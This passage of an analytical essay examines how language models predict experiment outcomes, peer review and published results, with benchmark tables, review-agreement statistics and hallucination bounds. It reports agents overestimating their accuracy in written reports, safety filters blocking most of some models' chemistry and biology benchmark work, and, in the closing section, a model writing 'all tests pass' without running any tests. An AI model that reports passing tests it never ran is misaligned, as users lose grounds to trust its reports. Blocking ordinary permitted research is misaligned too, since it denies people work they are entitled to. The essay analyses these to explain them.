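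However, the models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so how predictable an outcome was depended partly on the question. The experts could recognise which outcomes were more predictable, but the models could not identify them when prompted.

A model can state its confidence badly and still give sensible probabilities to tokens. On BrainBench, where the researchers measured confidence by the difference in loss between two abstracts, the models were right more often when they were more confident. Training on finished text directly rewards accurate token probabilities, but a scientific paper seldom includes a rating of how feasible it was to predict its results. *SciPredict* shows that models' stated confidence was unreliable, but it doesn't test whether the probabilities behind their answers were also unreliable.

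Giving the models a list of relevant facts written by specialists raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but lists the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. The models often already had the relevant information but failed to identify which facts mattered for the experiment.

### Ranking experiments with tools and a time limit

Like scientists, AI agents can now use more than their memory to answer a question. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to eight hours, web access, and a computer with a graphics processor on which they could install scientific software. An agent had to rank a set of experiments by a measured outcome, such as yield or electrical conductivity. In one task, it had to rank thirteen copper-catalysed reactions by yield, where the reactions differed only in the base that the chemists added.

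The benchmark has 116 tasks. The researchers built 100 public tasks from 85 papers that appeared in Nature Portfolio journals between January 2025 and August 2026, and they forbade the agents to look up the source papers or use results of the same type. The other 16 tasks are private and come from unpublished experiments on antibodies, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the submitted and the measured order, so random orders average 0.

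Tu and colleagues tested twelve models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives some of the results, with public scores adjusted for which tasks each model completed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have few scored tasks because safety filters stopped most of their work in biology, medicine and chemistry.

| Model | Public tasks scored | Public score | Private tasks scored | Private score |
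|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 3 | 0.420 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 12 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 14 | 0.405 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 12 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 16 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 15 | 0.392 |

The best public score was 0.478. The median run put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 70%, while guessing would give 50%. The experiment that an agent ranked first was the best one between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 16% for random orders.

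These numbers would probably be higher for an ordinary sample of experiments. The researchers tried to avoid series in which the outcome rises or falls with one quantity, such as a concentration, because an agent could rank them by extending the trend. They also chose 71 of the 100 public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's results in trial runs. But they made the tasks easier by avoiding groups with nearly equal results, where measurement error might decide the ranking.

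The private tasks were not selected using model scores, and the agents could neither look up nor remember their results. Twelve of the thirteen configurations (a model at a given effort) still did significantly better than random ranking. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had only two scored tasks. There are too few private tasks to tell which model is best, but the scores show that current models can predict something about experiments whose results are not in their training data.

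### More computing and the same accuracy

GPT-6 Astra ran at both medium and maximum effort, which provides a clean test of whether extra computation helps. The runs at maximum effort typically took 4.8 times as long and cost about $66 each, compared with $10 at medium effort. Their average score was 0.022 lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03 at the 95% confidence level.

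At maximum effort, the agent typically wrote its first complete ranking a quarter of the way through a run. That draft was already as accurate as its final answer, and as accurate as the answer it gave at medium effort. In 317 runs across all models, the agent changed a complete ranking before submitting it, and Tu and colleagues found no improvement on average.

Written reasoning had helped much more with short programs, where each step of reasoning could reproduce a step of the program. Predicting a chemical reaction offers no such steps to follow, because the methods section doesn't contain the rules that determine the outcome.

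Part of the explanation is that the agents lacked necessary information that no amount of thinking could replace, but the differences between agents show that this can't be all of it. On 46 of the 100 public tasks, at least one configuration scored above 0.5 while another did worse than guessing. These differences were not just luck, because when Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort five more times on 29 tasks, it tended to beat or trail the other models on the same tasks as before. So on many tasks, enough information was available for a good ranking, and some agents consistently used it better than others.

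### Simulating the wrong quantity

Many agents tried to calculate the outcome with physical simulations, such as quantum chemistry for the energies of molecules or molecular dynamics for the motion of atoms. No type of method had a detectable effect on the score. An accurate simulation helps only if it calculates the quantity that determines the measured result, and the agents had to choose that quantity themselves.

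One task asked for a ranking of eight fluorescent molecules by quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that a molecule sends out again as light. An excited molecule can lose its energy by emitting light, at a rate k_r, or in other ways, at a combined rate k_n. The quantum yield is

Φ = k_r / (k_r + k_n).

A molecule that emits quickly can still have a low yield if it loses energy even faster in other ways. If its emission rate k_r is 2 and its rate of other losses k_n is 8, in the same units, the yield is 20%. A molecule that emits half as fast but has a k_n of 1 has a yield of 50%.

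All thirteen configurations spent hours on quantum-chemical calculations for this task. Four ranked the molecules mainly by the strength of the light-emitting transition (related to k_r) and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Five ranked them by the other processes that deplete the excited state and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Both groups used similar tools, but the low-scoring agents calculated the part of the fraction that mattered less here.

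Another task concerned 271 recipes for a hydrogel, a water-filled material, and the force needed to pull each gel off glass. Ten agents reproduced the main connections between the ingredients and the force, and scored above 0.5. Another agent calculated how strongly the gel's building blocks stick to silica, the main component of glass, and scored −0.38. The calculation left out the softness and structure of the finished gel.

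Agents can also simulate the wrong thing by mistake. Three agents used the same kind of calculation to rank ligands, molecules that bind to a metal catalyst, in a cobalt-catalysed polymerisation. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scored 0.829 and the other two scored −0.429. One of these runs built a ligand with the wrong three-dimensional arrangement, and another left out hydrogen atoms even though its software had reported them missing.

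The agents often checked their calculations without checking whether they were relevant. A DeepSeek agent confirmed that its software could reproduce a known way that a molecule binds, treated this as a reason for confidence, and scored −0.600 on a task where four others scored 0.800. In another task, a DeepSeek agent compared six candidate rankings, but all six put the four colder reactions ahead of the four at 30 degrees. The highest-yielding reaction was one of the warmer ones, so further sampling could not have put it first.

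Simulation did help in some cases. In one task, a strain sensor's resistance had almost no overall trend across four temperatures. Ten of the thirteen agents submitted an order that rose or fell with temperature, and scored 0.222 or −0.222. Claude Opus 5.5 spent over seven hours modelling the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978. After its first draft, it reversed 27 pairs, 26 of them correctly.

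A well-chosen quantity can also make a simulation unnecessary. In a task about eleven cancer cell lines growing together, a DeepSeek agent looked up each line's genetic changes and worked out which lines depended on the protein each drug attacks. It predicted that those lines would shrink and the others would stay about the same. It took less than fifteen minutes and scored 0.809, higher than every other model on that task.

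### Errors that the agents share

Tu and colleagues found that submitted rankings from different configurations had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. On one cancer task, the rankings from eleven configurations correlated at 0.90 with one another but at only 0.27 on average with the measurements.

We should expect some of this gap even from good predictors. If two chemists knew the exact average yield of every reaction, they would rank the reactions identically, but random variation in the measured yields would keep both from scoring 1. The question is whether this variation is large enough to explain the gap.

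If the agents' errors were unrelated, two rankings that each correlated 0.33 with the measurements would correlate with each other at about 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. Under a simple statistical model, measurement error alone could explain a correlation of 0.52 instead only if the measured order correlated with the true order at about 0.46. Measurements that noisy are unlikely in studies that specialists had picked for reliable methods and clear differences. Most of the extra agreement therefore probably comes from mistakes the agents share.

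When experiments differed in a numerical condition such as temperature, the agents tended to rank them by it. A quarter of the rankings they submitted for such groups followed the condition almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured orders. In a task about six copper-gold electrodes, seven configurations ranked the electrodes by the proportion of the metals, all in the same order, and four gave the exact reverse. Both orders scored close to zero because the measured outcome was almost unrelated to the proportions.

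But ranking by an obvious trend is a sensible guess when nothing better is available, and the researchers had avoided experiments with simple trends. Comparing a quarter with 11% therefore exaggerates how often the habit would mislead a model on published results in general. Papers often do report steady increases, so following the trend may be close to the best calibrated guess for a predictor trained on them.

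Combining the agents' rankings helps only with errors they don't share. Averaging each experiment's rank across all configurations produced a ranking that scored 0.081 higher than the average submission. Because models can share errors, agreement among several of them gives less assurance about an experiment than agreement among several laboratories that have run it.

### Familiar regularities and unfamiliar measurements

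Two of the private tasks, both involving the same salt dissolved in different battery solvents, show how much success depends on the measured property. When the agents ranked ten solutions by how well they conduct ions, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked eight by electrochemical window, the range of voltages a solution withstands before it reacts, the twelve configurations that received scores got between −0.55 and 0.07.

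Conductivity probably follows well-known properties of solvents, such as how easily they flow, so textbook knowledge gets most of the order right. The measured window depends on which reaction starts first at the electrodes. The average score of −0.347 on the window task is worse than guessing, which suggests that the agents applied a common rule that pointed the wrong way in these measurements.

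The results are consistent with predictors that have learned many regularities and some mechanisms but can't reliably tell which ones apply to a new experiment. Human experts may have the same weakness. Tu and colleagues report no human scores, so their benchmark can't show whether any agent predicts better than humans. The surprise rates from molecular biology aren't comparable, because those scientists predicted different experiments and had worked on them for months.

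Experiments in social science may be easier to predict. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their *Nature* paper, which Tu and colleagues cite, that language models can predict the results of such experiments. In many of these studies, people read something and then report an opinion. The training text contains an enormous number of such reactions and far fewer descriptions of what an untested solvent does at an electrode.

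Modest knowledge of this kind improves next-token prediction only slightly. Suppose a results section states which of two catalysts gave the higher yield, and a model can pick the right one 64% of the time, like the median run on the public tasks. If the model gives its choice a probability of 64%, its average loss is 0.94 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip.

The agents tended to overestimate their accuracy in their written reports. In the 63 reports that stated an expected correlation, the median estimate was 0.61 and the median score was 0.49. Agents that gave higher estimates scored hardly any better than those that gave lower ones.

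## Reviewers: feedback that comes from other people

A referee who reads the invented chemistry paper might object that the discussion claims too much, ask why the chemists chose 80 degrees, suggest two papers to cite, and request that they run the reaction again. The first three comments come from reading and thinking, but the fourth leads to a new measurement. If the chemists repeat the reaction and get 71%, that number comes from the experiment, which the referee only requested. To find out what reviewers add to finished text, we therefore have to separate their opinions from the work that authors do in response.

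### What referees ask for

Stephen (2022), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, followed 40 papers on public health, psychology and peer review itself from preprint to publication. A preprint is a version that authors post online before a journal publishes the paper. The journals had also published the referees' reports and the authors' replies, so Stephen could sort 1,430 comments by theme and check which ones led to changes. About 30% of the comments concerned method, 30% theory and 29% writing. The table shows some of the themes:

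| What the referee raised | Comments | Share that led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 113 | 93.8% |
| Missing details | 99 | 90.9% |
| Unclear passages | 86 | 86.0% |
| Literature to consider | 69 | 44.9% |
| Missing background | 43 | 79.1% |
| Other or additional analyses | 43 | 37.2% |
| Problems with the method | 31 | 51.6% |

Authors changed something in response to 81.8% of the comments that weren't praise. Most of these changes needed no new research. In nearly two-thirds of the comments on method, reviewers asked for information, clarification or a justification. When reviewers asked for the participants' ages, for example, the authors already had them in their data and learned only that readers would want to know them.

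Requests for other analyses led to changes in 16 cases, about 1% of all comments. The result of a new analysis follows from data the authors already have, so it is computable feedback, even though a referee prompted it. Authors who refused such a request usually wrote back to defend their original choice.

References changed more, with 17.4% of all references in the two versions appearing only in the published one and 7.2% only in the preprint. At least 13 of the 69 comments that suggested literature recommended the referee's own work, and authors complied in seven of those cases. A predictor can't guess such citations from the paper's topic, as it could a citation to a famous study, because they depend on who reviewed the paper.

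The versions were otherwise very similar. Ninety-five percent of the pairs scored at least 0.9 on a measure that compares how often each word appears in two texts, where 1 means identical proportions. However, adding a single "not" could reverse a paper's conclusion and still leave the score close to 1, so we also need comparisons by people who read for meaning.

### How much papers change before publication

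*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 biomedical preprints from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic with their journal versions. Four people annotated the differences between the abstracts. A main conclusion had changed, beyond being worded more strongly or weakly, in 7.2% of the abstracts that were not about COVID-19 and 17.2% of those that were. Only one paper contradicted its preprint.

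In over three-quarters of the papers, the figures and tables stayed the same between the two versions or the authors only rearranged them. In about 23%, they gained or lost significant content. Authors usually show an important new experiment in a figure, so this suggests that few of the papers gained one.

Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, compared 547 preprints from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, with their later journal versions. The two versions agreed in interpretation in 96.2% of pairs and had identical main numerical results in 81.1%. In 66 of the 101 pairs whose numbers differed, the effect still had the same direction and statistical significance.

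Papers written in a hurry changed more. In *An evaluation of the preprints*, Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024) compared the full text of 60 preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak with their published versions. Numerical results changed in 53% of the papers and some part of the methods in 73%. At least one outcome was added in 58%, perhaps because reviewers had asked for more analyses. Most of the numerical changes were too small to affect a conclusion, but three papers reversed a conclusion. One was a survey in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. The researchers concluded in the preprint that people's knowledge of mpox was insufficient, but in the published version that it was sufficient, probably because they had dropped a question and changed the scoring.

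The choice of preprint version also affects these numbers. Sterian and colleagues used the first version of each preprint, while Janda and colleagues used the latest one, which could already include corrections.

The largest comparison so far covers 72,644 biomedical preprints. The researchers had a language model pick out the main claims in each pair of abstracts and judge how they had changed. About 10% of the claims changed substantially. Claims became more cautious in 8.4% of cases and more confident in 4.2%.

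Two researchers posted reviews of this analysis on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints. The first noted that the model apparently chose the claims after seeing both abstracts. If so, it would tend to choose claims that appear in both and could miss one that the authors had dropped. The second doubted the figures on caution because, in a test on 470 pairs, the model marked 120 as showing a shift in caution, while human judges marked only 52.

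The share of substantial changes also fell from 17% to 5.7% over the years, which the first reviewer found intriguing and unexplained. It possibly fell because a recent preprint can be in the sample only if a journal published it quickly. In Brierley and colleagues' sample, non-COVID-19 papers with unchanged abstracts took a median of 78 days to appear, compared with 113 days for those with minor changes.

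Other studies had similar findings. *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, by Malički, Jerončić and colleagues, pooled results from 67 studies published since 1978. Conclusions changed least often, while titles, author lists, conflict-of-interest statements and numerical results changed most often.

If 7.2% of papers change a main conclusion, a reader of the preprint needs at most 0.37 bits on average to learn whether that happened. A model that predicts preprints well would therefore need to learn little more about conclusions to predict published papers.

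### Rejected papers and earlier advice

These comparisons could underestimate how much reviewers contribute, since most include only papers that a journal eventually published. Janda and colleagues found that 77% of the medRxiv preprints from September 2020 had appeared in a journal two years later. The remaining 23% may include many that reviewers had good reasons to reject.

A filter that passes 77% of papers adds only 0.38 bits per paper, though, by the earlier calculation for checks that filter drafts. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions adds 2 bits per paper to its own collection, but much less to the literature as a whole, because authors submit rejected papers elsewhere. Eight of the studies that Malički and colleagues pooled compare rejected manuscripts with the versions that other journals later published, but these studies also leave out papers that never appeared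 anywhere.

Advice that authors received before posting a preprint is harder to measure. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of authors on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, said they had posted before getting reviews from their first-choice journal. Some of the others had already revised their papers in response to referees. Colleagues also comment on early drafts, and laboratory meetings like those that Dunbar taped shape the work before a draft exists. The comparisons between preprints and published papers miss this earlier feedback.

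Authors who expect a review may also be more careful, checking their statistics and toning down claims before anyone else sees the manuscript. This effect could be large, but comparing versions can't measure it. However, an author who imagines a referee's objection has received no information from outside. This care is part of the author's own thinking, and a model can learn to predict its results the same way it learns other habits of careful writers.

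The comparisons can also give reviewers too much credit. The second reviewer on PREreview points out that authors may revise a paper because preprint readers wrote to them, or because they had second thoughts.

*The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors*, a survey, avoids this problem by asking authors what they changed because of comments from a journal's reviewers or editors. Of those surveyed, 19.1% reported major changes to the results, 21.2% to the discussion or conclusions, and 13.2% to the methods. Authors decided for themselves what counted as major, but reviewers still appear to have more influence on COVID-19 papers than the abstracts alone would show. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison report on another study of COVID-19 preprints, about 90% of the data points survived peer review, with little change in the estimates.

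### Two committees for the same paper

A referee's opinion can be predicted from a manuscript only to the extent that other referees would agree with it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested how well reviewers agree in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, in which the committees disagreed about accepting 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees in the second experiment disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%.

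In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Many were borderline, and the disagreement rate drops to 16.0% if we exclude cases where a committee had noted that its decision could go the other way. But in 24 cases, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

These results are about what we would see if 54% of the papers had no chance of acceptance and the committees tossed a coin for each of the other 46%. Real papers surely have a wider range of chances, but the 23% disagreement rate limits prediction whatever that range is. If a randomly chosen committee would accept a paper with probability p, two independent committees disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The entropy of one committee's decision is at least twice that, or 4p(1 − p) bits, so the average over all papers is at least 0.46 bits.

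A predictor given only the acceptance rate has an average loss of 0.77 bits on these decisions. Learning the other committee's decision reduces that loss by only about 0.08 bits, and even knowing each paper's exact chance of acceptance would reduce it by at most 0.31 bits. The remaining uncertainty depends on who happened to review the paper, so superhuman inference from the manuscript can't remove it.

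Cortes and Lawrence trace the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. They split the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here f is the part of the judgment that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and ε is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once we correct for generosity, about half of the variation in scores comes from reviewers' personal opinions.

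The shared half isn't necessarily correct either. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers, though rejected papers with lower scores tended to receive fewer citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but a model that learned to predict scores perfectly could still be poor at recognising influential work.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found similar results in more recent data. It used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for papers submitted from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate may be somewhat higher. When Huang tested the method on the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, but the real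 committees had disagreed on 26.6%. One likely reason for the low estimate is that Huang's data contain only the final scores, which reviewers settled on after they had discussed the paper and moved closer to agreement.

Authors are poor at predicting this feedback, even though they know their papers best. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, their median estimate of the chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. An author who gave 70% every time would have an average loss of 1.42 bits, compared with 0.82 for someone who always gave the true rate. A predictor can therefore beat many authors on this question by being calibrated, without special insight into the research.

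### How well models predict reviewers

Referees work from much the same material as a language model. They have the manuscript and what they remember of other papers, and most write their reports without running code or experiments. Predicting a compiler's output requires following the program, and predicting a yield requires knowing about the reaction. Predicting a referee's report requires knowing what people in the field tend to say about such a manuscript, and language models learn this from ordinary text.

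Asking a model to write its own review tests this only indirectly, because the review may reflect the model's own assessment rather than a typical referee's. Models also tend to score papers higher than human reviewers do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave a set of ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and models from the Llama and Qwen families gave 7.9. The human scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.53 points on average. GPT-5 reproduced a little over half of that gap, and the Llama and Qwen models reproduced almost none of it. Subtracting a constant would correct the inflated averages, but it wouldn't help a model distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

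*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports better results on 504 papers from ICLR 2026. It measures how closely each score for a paper agrees with the average score from that paper's other human reviewers, with 1 meaning identical scores. Agreement was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.835 for human reviewers.

This does not establish superhuman prediction of referees, because guessing the same score for every paper can also beat the human baseline. With the variances that Cortes and Lawrence found, a human reviewer's score typically differs from the average of three other reviewers' scores by 1.4 points. Giving every paper the overall average score would typically be only 1.3 points off, because it adds no personal opinion. Knowing exactly the part of the score that each paper's reviewers share would reduce the error to 0.7 points.

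Sonnet did learn something from the papers, however. It gave a randomly chosen accepted paper a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the simple coin-toss picture of NeurIPS, a perfect judge of papers would reach about 85%. Huang's formula, which uses the human reviewers' final scores, reached 93% on earlier ICLR papers. The conferences and years differ, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but the advantage of having the reviewers' scores probably comes mostly from knowing what those particular reviewers thought.

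Models do worse on finer distinctions. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated papers chosen for a talk higher than those accepted only as posters. Human ratings differed clearly between the talk and poster papers.

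The human ratings had an unfair advantage because they helped decide which papers got a talk. The manuscripts may also contain little for a model to detect. In the 2021 experiment, one NeurIPS committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three.

### Which objections a referee will raise

The changes in a finished paper usually respond to particular comments, which are harder to predict than decisions or scores because a referee could say so many things. Careful readers can raise very different problems. The two PREreview reviews of the analysis of 72,644 preprints, for example, share no major criticism. One concentrated on how the model had selected claims, and the other on preprints that never reached a journal and on the measure of caution.

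*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measures this overlap on a large scale. It uses a detector to flag reviews that a language model probably wrote or edited. Two unflagged reviews of the same paper shared 10.8% of their critiques at ICLR 2026 and 14.5% at ICLR 2027. A model that reproduced one referee's report word for word would therefore still miss most of the next referee's critiques.

The amount of overlap researchers find depends on how they decide whether two comments match. An earlier study of GPT-4, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found that 39% of the model's comments overlapped with those of an individual human reviewer. Two human reviewers overlapped to a comparable degree, so by this measure GPT-4's comments predicted a reviewer's comments about as well as another reviewer's did.

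But models can match the average overlap and still raise different kinds of objections. GPT-4 was about a tenth as likely as human reviewers to comment on novelty. The three newer models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested complained more often about missing comparisons with earlier methods, while human reviewers complained more often about computing costs. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), model-written reviews also draw heavily on the appendix for a paper's weaknesses.

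Recent human reviews are an unreliable standard for such comparisons because a model may have helped write them. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* therefore takes its human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. Its model-written reviews cover papers from ICLR 2027, because the older papers and their reviews have been public for years and were probably in the models' training data.

A referee's objection often appears in the published paper only as a softer verb, an extra reference or a sentence about limitations. A next-token predictor can learn how common these changes are in a given kind of paper without inferring what any particular referee said. For example, if many referees would object to a small sample, many papers with small samples will include a sentence about that limitation, and the model can learn to predict one. It has no comparable way to predict a reference that only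 one referee in twenty would have requested.

Reviewers' use of language models may make their comments easier to predict. *Twice-Told Critiques* finds that, in a sample of journals, two reviews of the same paper overlap 5.4 percentage points more when a detector flags both as model-written than when it flags neither. At ICLR, the overlap between reviews rose by 9.3 points from 2026 to 2027, compared with 3.7 points for pairs of unflagged reviews. Similar wording could explain part of the difference, because it makes critiques easier to match, and the detector also flags many human reviews that a model has only polished. But if models do repeat one another's objections, a second model-written review gives authors less new information than one written by a person would.

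## What a model writes when it has consulted nothing

A model that gives probabilities to the tokens of a chemistry paper can also write one. Software draws a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any language model can both predict and generate text, but that the two tasks have different standards for a good result. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" has made a useful prediction. A model that writes such sentences from scratch will produce mostly false ones, because it has no record of what anyone ate.

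### From a forecast to a table of results

Suppose the invented chemistry paper contains a table of yields for five catalysts, and the context leaves ten values equally likely for each. A perfectly calibrated model gives each value a probability of 10%. Its loss on the chemists' real table is 16.6 bits, which is the information the five measurements would have supplied.

When the same model writes the table, it has to write one number in each row, such as 71, 78, 74, 70 and 76. That is one of 100,000 equally likely tables, so it almost certainly differs from the real one. The missing 16.6 bits now come from the software's random numbers instead of from five flasks.

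The invented yields have the usual size and precision, and over thousands of papers their distribution would match that of real yields. Always choosing the most probable token wouldn't help, because the model would then write the same invented table every time. Either way, the model would then write a discussion section explaining why the second catalyst did best, based on the invented numbers.

The model could instead write that nobody has run the reactions, but published papers almost never continue that way, because chemists who haven't run a reaction have no results to publish. Kalai and Vempala similarly remark that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence to admit ignorance when its training data contain hardly any sentences that end that way.

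### How often a calibrated model must be wrong

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated model produces them. They consider factoids, which are arbitrary statements whose truth a learner can't work out from its other training data, such as who ate what on Tuesday. Each of the n training documents contains at most one factoid, and all factoids in the training data are true. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training documents, any learning method gives a model with

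hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true factoids and H the number of false ones that the model could write.

The monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in a sample, comes from an old statistical estimate. If half the facts in a large sample appear only once, about half the facts in further documents will be new. A calibrated model therefore gives about half its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all the new statements it writes are false.

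Calibration here applies to whole statements, not tokens. Statements the model writes with a given probability must appear about that often in real text. Kalai and Vempala note that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on single words but mostly wrote gibberish.

The bound's conditions matter for research papers. For a single yield with ten plausible values, there are nine false statements for every true one, so the term 300 × F/H is 33 and the bound gives no information. For the table of five yields, there are 99,999 false tables for every true one, and the term falls to 0.003. The bound also requires that no unseen factoid be far more probable than the average unseen one, which is only roughly true of yields.

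The bound also does not cover systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic or the output of a short program, which a learner can get right by learning the rule.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that "fact" in this framework means only a statement that the distribution of documents can produce. A yield that a chemist would really obtain counts as a hallucination if no document would ever report it.

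Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument, which links writing to recognising. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then test this classifier on an equal mix of statements from the training distribution, all of them valid, and errors picked uniformly at random. If it misclassifies a share m of the mix, the model's error rate when it writes satisfies

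error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

Because the mix is half and half, 2m is the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of real text at or below it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/E, so the share of errors above the threshold is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of real text at or below the threshold differs by at most δ from the probability that the model writes a statement from that region. Such a statement is either an error or valid, and the total probability of the valid ones is at most V/E. Adding these terms gives the bound.

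Training with log loss keeps δ small. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ near zero.

They also improve on the 2023 bound for questions with arbitrary answers. Suppose 100 million training examples each give the yield of a reaction, each reaction has ten equally likely yields, and 90% of the examples concern a reaction that appears only once. Their formula implies that a perfectly calibrated model asked about reactions from the same distribution will state a wrong yield at least 66% of the time. They also describe an algorithm that would be wrong at most about 81% of the time, roughly what we would expect from guessing among ten values on 90% of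 the questions.

A model can avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it no longer matches the training text and δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for models with no training after pre-training.

### Imitating someone who could see more

The chemists wrote their table after looking at something the model can't see. Researchers in imitation learning, where a machine learns to act from recordings of an expert, study the same problem. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from silent recordings of human drivers who were reacting to car horns.

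Let c stand for what only the expert knows and h for what both can see. The expert takes action a with probability P(a|c,h). An imitator that has only h can at best reproduce the average over everything that the expert might have known:

P(a|h) = Σ P(c|h) × P(a|c,h), summed over all possible c.

Next-token training pushes a model toward this average, because log loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the true ones given its context. In the chemistry paper, c is what happened in the flasks, and the average is the even spread over ten yields. An action sampled from the average is one that some expert would take in some situation, but often not in the current one.

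*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. Recordings of the expert show each box opened half the time, so a model that learns from them without being given the prize's location opens a box at random and finds the frog in half of its games.

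The model's forecast of the result is even worse than its choice of box. In the recordings, every opened box contained a prize, so after opening a box at random, the model assigns a 100% probability to finding a prize, when the correct probability is 50%.

### "All tests pass"

The same thing can happen with "all tests pass", a sentence programmers often write. Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs are correct. The programmers test every program and write the sentence only when it is true. All 600 correct programs pass, and so do 12 of the 400 incorrect ones, because the tests miss their faults. Of the 612 programs with the sentence, 98% are correct.

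A model that learns from these texts writes "all tests pass" after 61.2% of programs, just as the programmers did. But it runs nothing, and in this example it can't tell its good programs from its bad ones. If it writes 1,000 programs of the same average quality, the sentence is spread evenly over them:

| Who writes "all tests pass" | After correct programs | After incorrect programs | Share correct |
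|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who ran the tests | 600 | 12 | 98% |
| A model that ran nothing | 367 | 245 | 60% |

The model predicts the sentence with the right frequency, but the code has a 60% chance of being correct whether or not the sentence comes with it.

The difference lies in what caused the words. A programmer wrote them because the tests had passed, so a reader who observes them learns something about the code. When the model produces them, a random draw has chosen them, and the draw had no connection with any test. Ortega and colleagues express this with a notation from the study of causes, in which do(x) means that someone set x from outside instead of finding it so. With "correct" for the event that the code is correct and "pass" for the sentence, the two probabilities are

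P(correct | pass) = 0.98 and P(correct | do(pass)) = 0.60.

All of a next-token predictor's training text came from people who had run the tests, so it learns only how reliable tested programs are. If it writes a program without testing it and continues the text on that basis, it may recommend the program for release with 98% confidence.

The mistake also weakens later corrections. Suppose a user reports a strange result that is ten times as likely if the code is wrong as if it is right. If the probability that the code is correct was 60% before the report, it should fall to 13%. A model that treats its own sentence as the record of a real run starts at 98% and ends at 83%.

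Real models can judge code to some extent by reading it, as the patch experiments showed. If a model wrote the sentence mostly after programs it had good reason to consider correct, the share would be between 60% and 98%.

### Taking one's own choices for an expert's

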